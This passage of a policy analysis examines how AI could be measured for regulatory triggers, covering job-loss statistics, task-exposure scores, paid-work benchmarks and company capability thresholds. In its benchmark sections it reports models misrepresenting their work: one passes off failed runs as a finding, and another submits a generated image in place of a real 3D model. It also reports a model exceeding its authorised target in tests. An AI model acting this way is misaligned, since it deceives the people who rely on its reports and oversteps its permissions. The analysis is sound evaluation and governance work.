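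In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run to 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI, so the decision would have smaller consequences than before.

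The panel solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI, which stood to gain from a finding of AGI, still decided when to ask for one, and the announcement included no test for the panel to apply. The companies used a measurable quantity elsewhere in the same deal, agreeing that Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before any declaration.

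The panel arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38b* (2026) cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Willison reads the wording on technology progress as the end of the AGI clause.

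OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the "AGI era" less than five months later, at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The claim did not trigger any mandatory government check either. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

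OpenAI did act on a different measurement of the same model. It had determined that Astra's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold in its own safety framework. It slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The capability threshold covered a particular ability and was tied to a response, whereas the AGI definition covered the whole economy and by September nothing in the contract depended on it.

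Labour substitution may still be measurable. The two companies were bargaining over billions of dollars, and any definition precise enough to settle the question would have made one of them poorer. A statistical agency has no such financial interest. Governments already measure unemployment every month, although that concept is debatable too, because they settled on a convention and kept to it. But seven years after signing, the two companies had published no way to tell whether a system met the charter's phrase, which is a reason not to write that phrase into law and leave the measurement for later.

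### What the labour data show in late 2026

The most quoted American figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's latest count, gives 20,992 cuts attributed to AI in November, or 28 per cent of that month's total. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21 per cent of all cuts and 160 per cent more than a year earlier. They have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since the firm began tracking it as a separate reason in 2023.

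By contrast, employers announced 692,510 total job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than in the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Government cuts, for example, fell by 92 per cent. A trigger based on AI's share of layoffs could therefore fire partly because other layoffs had fallen.

The monthly series is also very uneven. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that employers had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by July, an average of about 16,000 a month. Subtracting that total and November's from the eleven-month figure leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October together. A trigger set at 10,000 a month would have been off in all three months and on again in November. The sixteenfold rise from October to November came from a few large employers announcing plans, not from a matching improvement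 in AI's ability to replace people. Some of those plans stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

Human Resources Director points out that the count relies on the reasons employers give, which are not independently checked. Some employers may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, while others may not mention AI for fear of bad publicity. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that claims of AI replacing workers en masse don't match the data. The scale of the cuts is consistent with her view, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics ordinarily records more than 1.5 million US layoffs and discharges a month, and even November's AI figure would be under 2 per cent of that.

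The unemployment rate does not show mass replacement either. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts it at 4.1 per cent in October, and HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts it at 4.0 per cent in November. But the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it counts a translator who now drives a delivery van as employed.

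### Young workers in exposed occupations

If employers respond to AI by hiring less, the effect should appear first among people looking for a first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for this effect in monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do, and tracked employment by age group from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to mid-2025. They also compared workers within the same firm and month, so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

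Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms and classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to bring in generative AI. Junior employment fell at adopters relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior staff rather than dismissing more, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the decline.

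The cause is still in dispute. In 2022, interest rates rose sharply and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within a firm controls for shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not for a shock that mainly affects its junior programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs. This weakens the rival explanations but does not rule them out, because firms that cut back often stop hiring beginners first.

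Broader studies have found little effect on the labour market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. It ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

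These findings are compatible, because a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties in some occupations barely changes a national average. But all four studies use data from 2025 or earlier, before AI agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. They therefore provide little evidence of how much work AI replaced in 2026, and a trigger that relied on research of this quality would always lag by a year or more.

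### Making employers report

Better reporting could shorten the wait. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The vacancy figures are the most valuable part of the bill, since no existing statistic records them.

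The bill would still depend on each employer's opinion about causes, and employers seem more willing to mention AI in an announcement than on a government form. In March 2025 New York added a box to its mandatory layoff notices for employers to tick if automation or AI contributed to the cuts. Bloomberg reported a few months later that none had ticked it. Across the country, employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 announced cuts that year.

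A reporting law of this kind provides a measured quantity but sets no threshold value and attaches no duty to it. A legislature could add both later, but it would first have to decide how far it can rely on self-reported causes.

### Benefits that start automatically

Social insurance has used automatic triggers for decades, and they apply regardless of what caused the unemployment. Under the federal-state Extended Benefits programme, unemployed people in a state can draw up to 13 more weeks of benefit once the share of insured workers claiming benefit averages at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. States may add a second test based on the total unemployment rate, starting at 6.5 per cent.

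The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster national version in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019). The government would send money to households when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. As written, either design would respond to mass replacement of workers by AI.

Restricting a benefit for dismissed workers to those who lost their jobs to AI would probably make it worse. A dismissed translator needs rent money whether the cause was software or a recession. The United States had a similar restriction in Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost jobs to imports. Officials had to investigate each group's claim that trade had contributed to its losses, and the programme stopped taking new petitions in 2022.

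However, a graduate who never finds a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so general triggers based on the insured unemployment rate miss the group for which the evidence of an AI effect is strongest. A trigger based on the employment rate of people in their early twenties would fit that evidence better.

### Whether one trigger can serve both purposes

For social insurance, a labour-substitution trigger measures something very close to the harm, because it tracks lost work and the government pays people who have lost it. A delay is acceptable because the government can backdate payments, and any money it spends on a false alarm still goes to households.

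None of those conditions holds when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe. A pathogen or a cyberattack can do its damage without anyone losing a job first, and safeguards adopted afterwards can't prevent that damage. An unreleased model may not have replaced anyone outside the company that developed it. In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities. AI-attributed layoffs were averaging under 3,000 a month at the time, so a trigger based on layoffs would have been least likely to prompt oversight then.

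An unemployment rate describes a country and doesn't identify a developer or a model. If it crossed a threshold, a regulator still couldn't tell which company should add safeguards, and requiring all of them to do so would again require a separate scope trigger. Unemployment benefits tied to the rate avoid this problem because the government has to act, not a developer.

The best argument for a shared trigger is that labour substitution can itself contribute to a slow catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and companies serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces those people, the dependence weakens, and so does the public's power to correct institutions that turn against it. Humanity could then lose control permanently without any single model doing anything dramatic. If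 labour substitution is one of the causes of this danger, a measure of it does not need to be justified as a proxy. The same figures that trigger payments to displaced workers could also trigger duties to keep people in charge of important functions.

That is a serious reason to track substitution, and SB 53's single-incident definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. But it requires a different measurement from those now on offer. Losing ten thousand customer service jobs would matter a great deal to a benefits office but would barely change the balance of power between people and institutions. Replacing a few hundred staff in a tax authority, a military command or a power-grid control room could change it more, and those staff might move to other jobs without appearing in any layoff count. A trigger for this danger would have to be based on which decisions AI had taken over and whether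 trained staff could still take them back.

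## Task exposure and tests built from paid work

Job records show only what employers have already done with AI. To estimate sooner how much paid work AI could do, researchers either rate lists of job tasks or give models real assignments and grade the results. A regulator could use these figures without waiting for job losses. Graded assignments also produce a score for a particular model, which employment statistics cannot provide.

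### How an exposure score is built

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the exposure scores that most later work builds on. They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality. They marked a task as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time, and as exposed with software if someone would first have to build tools around the model. The raters were the authors, contractors experienced in reviewing model output, and GPT-4.

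In the main version of the score, a directly exposed task counts as 1 and an unexposed task as 0. A task that needs extra software counts as 0.5, because building the software takes further investment. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation get twice the weight of supplemental ones. The table shows this calculation for translators, using invented tasks and ratings. The narrow version counts tasks that need extra software as 0, and the broad version counts them as 1.

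| Task | Weight | Rating | Narrow | Main | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate documents | 2 | Chatbot alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Check finished translations | 2 | Chatbot alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpret at live meetings | 2 | Needs software | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Settle requirements with clients | 2 | Not exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compile glossaries | 1 | Chatbot alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train new translators | 1 | Not exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
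| Total | 10 | | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Dividing by the total weight gives exposure of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The choice of version matters far more across the whole economy. According to the human ratings, about 3 per cent of American workers had at least half of their tasks exposed on the narrow version, 19 per cent on the main version and 49 per cent on the broad one. A law that applied once a fifth of the workforce reached that level would apply only on the broad version.

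Exposure also doesn't mean replacement, and Eloundou and colleagues deliberately didn't separate tasks AI would take over from tasks it would help people do. Their study gave barbers a fairly high exposure rating, and they acknowledged several weaknesses in their method. Their raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations, GPT-4's labels changed with the wording of its instructions, and a list of tasks may omit skills that a job needs but nobody writes down.

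### Newer ratings of the same work

Later work has shown that exposure scores depend heavily on the rater. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that when another team gave the 2023 instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Much laboratory science is work of the second kind, which is a problem for anyone using these scores to assess biological danger.

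Studies disagree even on whether scientists are among the more exposed workers. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations relying heavily on science skills tended to have lower exposure. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) found that the most exposed roles were in highly skilled scientific and technical professions. Its index showed some exposure in 94 per cent of jobs in 2023/24, but only 13 per cent scored above 0.5.

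In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET, rather than estimating which tasks they could do, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. Abilities mostly improved steadily and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. If a measure rises steadily, developers get some notice before they reach a threshold set on it. However, the finding covers only work that a model can do in text, and provides little evidence about abilities that ordinary jobs don't require.

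A score built from ratings has a basic defect as a trigger because it can apply too early. Raters assessing the models of 2023 put around half of all American work tasks within reach on the broad version of the score. A rule set at that level could have applied about three years before OpenAI judged that a model's hacking abilities might be critical.

### Possible use and actual use

Anthropic published a different kind of index, called observed exposure, in March 2026. It keeps the 2023 ratings but counts a task as covered only if people use Claude, Anthropic's model, for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. The index then averages across tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes.

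Suppose the translators spend half of their time translating documents, and people use Claude as an assistant for this task. This adds 0.25 to observed exposure. The translators spend another 5 per cent of their time on glossaries, which firms automate entirely, and this adds 0.05. If no other task appears often enough in Claude's logs to count, observed exposure is 0.30, half of the 0.60 in the table's main version.

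Observed exposure is often well below possible exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, Anthropic put possible exposure at 94 per cent and observed exposure at 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 per cent, while 30 per cent of workers had none, among them cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Some gaps come from law or habit rather than inability. For example, the 2023 raters judged that a chatbot could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it.

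The upper figure in that comparison describes models from early 2023, so it probably understates what current ones could do. The lower figure covers only one company's products and misses work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. Usage logs also differ between companies. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared task-level figures from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot with its own national survey, and every pair had a correlation below 0.4.

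They trace much of the disagreement to how companies sort chats. A classifier has the text of the conversation but usually not the user's occupation, so it labels both a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper as editing. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations went into a single editing category, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

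The survey avoids this problem by asking workers which of their own tasks they use AI for. Possible exposure explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on the score used. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 71 per cent of special education teachers and 49 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about double what common exposure measures predict. Adoption depends on how much freedom people have at work and on what the law and their employers allow, none of which affects what a criminal could do with a model. A model also has no outside users until its developer releases it.

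### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Testing models on assignments from real jobs removes both the guesswork and the dependence on popularity. The two best-known tests are from autumn 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* at OpenAI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
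|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals in 44 well-paid desk occupations, drawing on their own work | Mostly freelancers selling past projects from the platform Upwork |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Graders | Experts from the occupation, who see unlabelled work | Trained workers and subject experts |
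| Success | At least as good as the professional's version | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations GDPval covers. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP and picked from each the five occupations with the largest total pay among those whose tasks are at least 60 per cent digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the tasks, which typically call for reports, spreadsheets or slides. Each task has a request and usually some reference files. Arora (2025) records in *GDPVAL* that, three months after the launch, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons.

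The Remote Labor Index follows the freelance market instead. Its projects include 3D models, floor plans, animation, audio and data analysis, and the median price was $200. By July 2026 the best result had risen to 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The first figure announced for Fable 5 was 16.1 per cent. US export controls had interrupted the run after 218 of the 240 projects, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported.)

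Grading is difficult in both tests. Two experts comparing the same GDPval work agreed 71 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94 per cent, but 97.5 per cent of submissions fail, and two graders who guessed at random in those proportions would agree about 95 per cent of the time.

### Newer tests

In APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, models use ordinary office software to carry out multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, built the tasks with professionals from those fields. The best score in September 2026 was 75.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

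Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's own work, from designing graphics to planning research, and graded the output against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, with 65 per cent of the required items, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the newer models met the employee standard either.

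The results exclude work that AI can already do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes automation look further off than it is.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, rejects sampling by share of GDP. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models repay their cost. Their test covers 11 such fields, including cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI research itself, and omits government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialist data suppliers helped make its 206 tasks. The best model scored 12 per cent when the test launched in early November 2026.

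### Why the success rates differ so much

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. A regulator with a threshold at half of paid work would have concluded that the model was well above it using GDPval, but far below it using the Remote Labor Index.

The kind of work probably explains more of the difference in results between the two tests than the longer projects in the second. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. GDPval is weighted towards documents, which models handle well. A freelance client may want an animation timed to a voice-over or a 3D model of a ring, which requires an agent to operate specialist software and judge the result by eye.

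The freelance projects are also harder to complete in full. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, it meets all ten only 35 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent per requirement, it meets all ten 1.3 per cent of the time. Epoch's results show the same effect within a single test, where output that earned 65 per cent of the marks included no acceptable work. Real failures tend to cluster, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it explains why the same threshold can't be used for scores on parts of a project and scores on finished work.

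Scores also depend on the test setup. On GDPval, instructions to check the work more carefully were alone enough to raise GPT-5's results by five percentage points. For the July results on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second AI agent to criticise drafts. Part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent therefore comes from the better setup. A law would need to specify the test, its version, the tools and the spending limit, or a score could change without any change to the model.

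### Capability tests with an economic sample

Tests built from paid work are capability evaluations in method, because someone runs a model under stated conditions and grades its output. Their economic content comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval weights the economy by wages, while the Remote Labor Index reports "dollars earned" out of a possible $143,991. The scheme that Bommasani and colleagues proposed to California would classify the scores as properties of the model, along with the results of a hacking test, and separately from revenue or layoffs.

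Tests built from paid work are the most usable economic measures for oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that adoption and growth figures lag behind the technology, since earlier inventions took years or decades to spread, whereas a test can assess a model before anyone buys it. A developer can even test a model that it never releases.

The cost of human grading is a practical obstacle. For GDPval's main results, three graders each judged three samples from a model on 220 tasks. That is 1,980 comparisons per model at more than an hour each, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. Automated grading saves money but can change which models meet a legal threshold. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge that gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while human graders gave it 6.25 per cent. If the threshold were 15 per cent, both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would have exceeded it on the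 automated judge's scores, but neither would have on the human graders' scores. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is enough for tracking progress but not for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on tests built from paid work to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession.

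### Does skill at paid work predict danger?

Let sᵢ be a model's success rate on one kind of task. A paid-work score is a weighted average, Σ wᵢsᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are based on wages or the supply of freelance projects. A measure of danger would be Σ hᵢsᵢ, where the weights hᵢ are based on the harm each kind of task could cause. The choice of weights matters a great deal if abilities develop separately, but hardly at all if the success rates all rise together, because either sum can then substitute for the other.

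There are good reasons to expect economically useful and dangerous abilities to rise together. Breaking into a network takes much the same skills as demanding office work: reading documentation, writing and repairing code, operating unfamiliar software and keeping to a plan for hours. Planning a biological attack or escaping a developer's control would also draw on many of these skills. Developers train one general model and sell it for many uses, so improvements that make it better at analysis are likely to make it better at hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement fits this view. The model led in professional work, computer use and cybersecurity at the same time, and scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The broad, steady improvement that Mertens and colleagues found also fits.

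This is a good reason to examine more closely any model that does unusually well on paid work. It doesn't show where to set a threshold, and the case for using paid-work scores to set one is much weaker.

A model could gain a dangerous ability with little change in its total score. GDPval has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so mastering one occupation adds at most 2.3 percentage points to the score on the full set. If OpenAI added a 45th occupation consisting only of hacking tasks, a model that went from failing all of them to passing all of them would gain 2.2 points, less than the 4.7-point margin of error stated for the top APEX-Agents score. Work with pathogens would affect the score even less, because few people do it for a living and GDPval leaves out physical tasks. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work, as well as back-end programming, which its graders can't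 easily check in a web browser.

Averages also hide differences between models. GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's general index of AI capabilities in September 2026 but scored 164 on its software engineering part, behind Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch also tracks cybersecurity on a separate scale, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) used in *The Epoch Brief* to put the best openly downloadable model six to seven months behind the best closed ones. No score based on paid work would show this gap in hacking ability.

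Astra is the hardest case to handle with economic scores alone. In October, it could not produce any work that Epoch would have accepted from an employee, but OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release because of its hacking abilities. A rule triggered only when AI could do an ordinary research job to an ordinary standard would still not have applied.

A low score on paid work is poor evidence that a model is safe, partly because an attacker can discard failed attempts, while a client rejects a floor plan with one wrong dimension. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries. This reasoning applies best to cyberattacks, where another attempt takes little effort and may go unnoticed. It applies less to biological weapons, where each attempt uses up materials and takes weeks.

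The risk of losing control of a model depends on what the model tends to do as well as on its skill. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and the more capable Astra never did. Tests built from paid work can reveal bad conduct by accident. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. The index recorded this as a failed project, as it would have recorded poor work submitted honestly.

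GDPx comes closest to answering the objection about sampling, since it includes cybersecurity, biology and AI research. But its makers chose those fields because customers will pay for them, and a biology task that a drug company would pay for may not resemble the steps that make a pathogen more dangerous. The average score also hides differences between fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November but called it bad at software engineering. A regulator worried about hacking would have to look only at the cybersecurity results, and would do better with tasks chosen for the harm they could do.

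## Capability evaluations as triggers

Testers who choose tasks by their potential for harm have to work backwards from a disaster. The leading developers already do this for a few dangers, such as biological attacks. They describe how a model might contribute to an attack, decide how much ability would be too much, and test new models for that ability. Under their safety frameworks, the result helps determine which safeguards a model needs.

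### From a feared harm to a duty

Suppose the feared harm is a cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals. The first step is to describe how it could happen. A criminal group would have to break into a well-defended network, spread from machine to machine and disable important systems before anyone stopped it. Few groups have the skill to do that, so the tests should measure whether an AI system can break into a well-defended network without an expert guiding each move.

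A threshold then sets the level of ability that triggers oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

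Nobody can responsibly test a model on a working hospital, so testers need stand-ins, such as collections of software flaws or simulated company networks. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Slower checks, such as expert assessments and laboratory studies, can follow.

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. If the company plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might.

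An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs a high score with other evidence and recommends a response, which OpenAI's leaders accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. A model at the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

The early steps matter most, because an excellent test of the wrong ability gives no protection. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new to frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people or $1 billion, so a model could stay below all of OpenAI's thresholds and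 still pose a catastrophic risk under the law. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers smaller harms. In May 2026, it also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and EU law (OpenAI, 2026).

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

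The same capability can carry very different risks, depending on how many malicious people can access the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause a disaster rather than how likely it was to, which can make a threshold too strict.

A risk threshold could help set a capability threshold, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI help leads to a successful biological attack, and 20 people a year would try to use a model for one. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. If safeguards stop 18 of the 20 from getting any useful help, the limit for each of the other two rises to 1 in 20,000.

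No practical experiment could detect a difference that small, and the number of would-be attackers is a guess. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but less reliable in use. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

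That extra step has two benefits. A company that measures every danger in deaths or dollars can check whether it is being much stricter about hacking than about biology. And if it sets its limit beforehand, it will find it harder to accept whatever risk it later finds. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't specify what probability would be sufficient. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide that, since the public bears the risk.

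### Three frameworks on biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best risk for comparing company frameworks because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for them. The comparison below uses OpenAI's framework (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its policy by the end of May 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework.

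| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Meaningful help that enables a novice with basic technical training to make a known weapon | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making known weapons | Help for people with low to moderate resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Higher threshold | Help that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or a model that can do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no human | Significant help for expert-backed teams in making new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | None |
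| Tests | Automated tests, then expert or laboratory studies if needed | Knowledge tests, expert probing and trials with human users | Early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
| Duty at the lower threshold | Safeguards against misuse before release, and protection against theft | Safeguards against misuse and theft | A written safety case, which a company body must approve before general release, and protection against theft |
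| Duty at the higher threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Explain the risk and the safeguards in a published report | – |

The wording affects which models qualify. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the measured help doesn't shrink as AI use spreads. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" includes likelihood, which makes its threshold the closest of the three to a risk threshold. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because it depends on the company's own scenarios and estimates.

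The duties differ more than the thresholds do. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new ones as "more flexible responses". One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

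The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. It relies on regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap and, in some cases, outside review. According to TIME, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic therefore kept the capability thresholds but weakened the duty attached to them. The argument for this is reasonable but limited. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the promise to pause was much of the reason the test results mattered. Under a flexible policy, the people who want to sell the model also decide whether a result matters.

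OpenAI has a similar but milder provision. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than that developer and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under both policies, a company's duty depends partly on what its competitors do, which is a good reason to put the duty in a law that binds them all. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

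### The cyber case: Astra and Zero Energy

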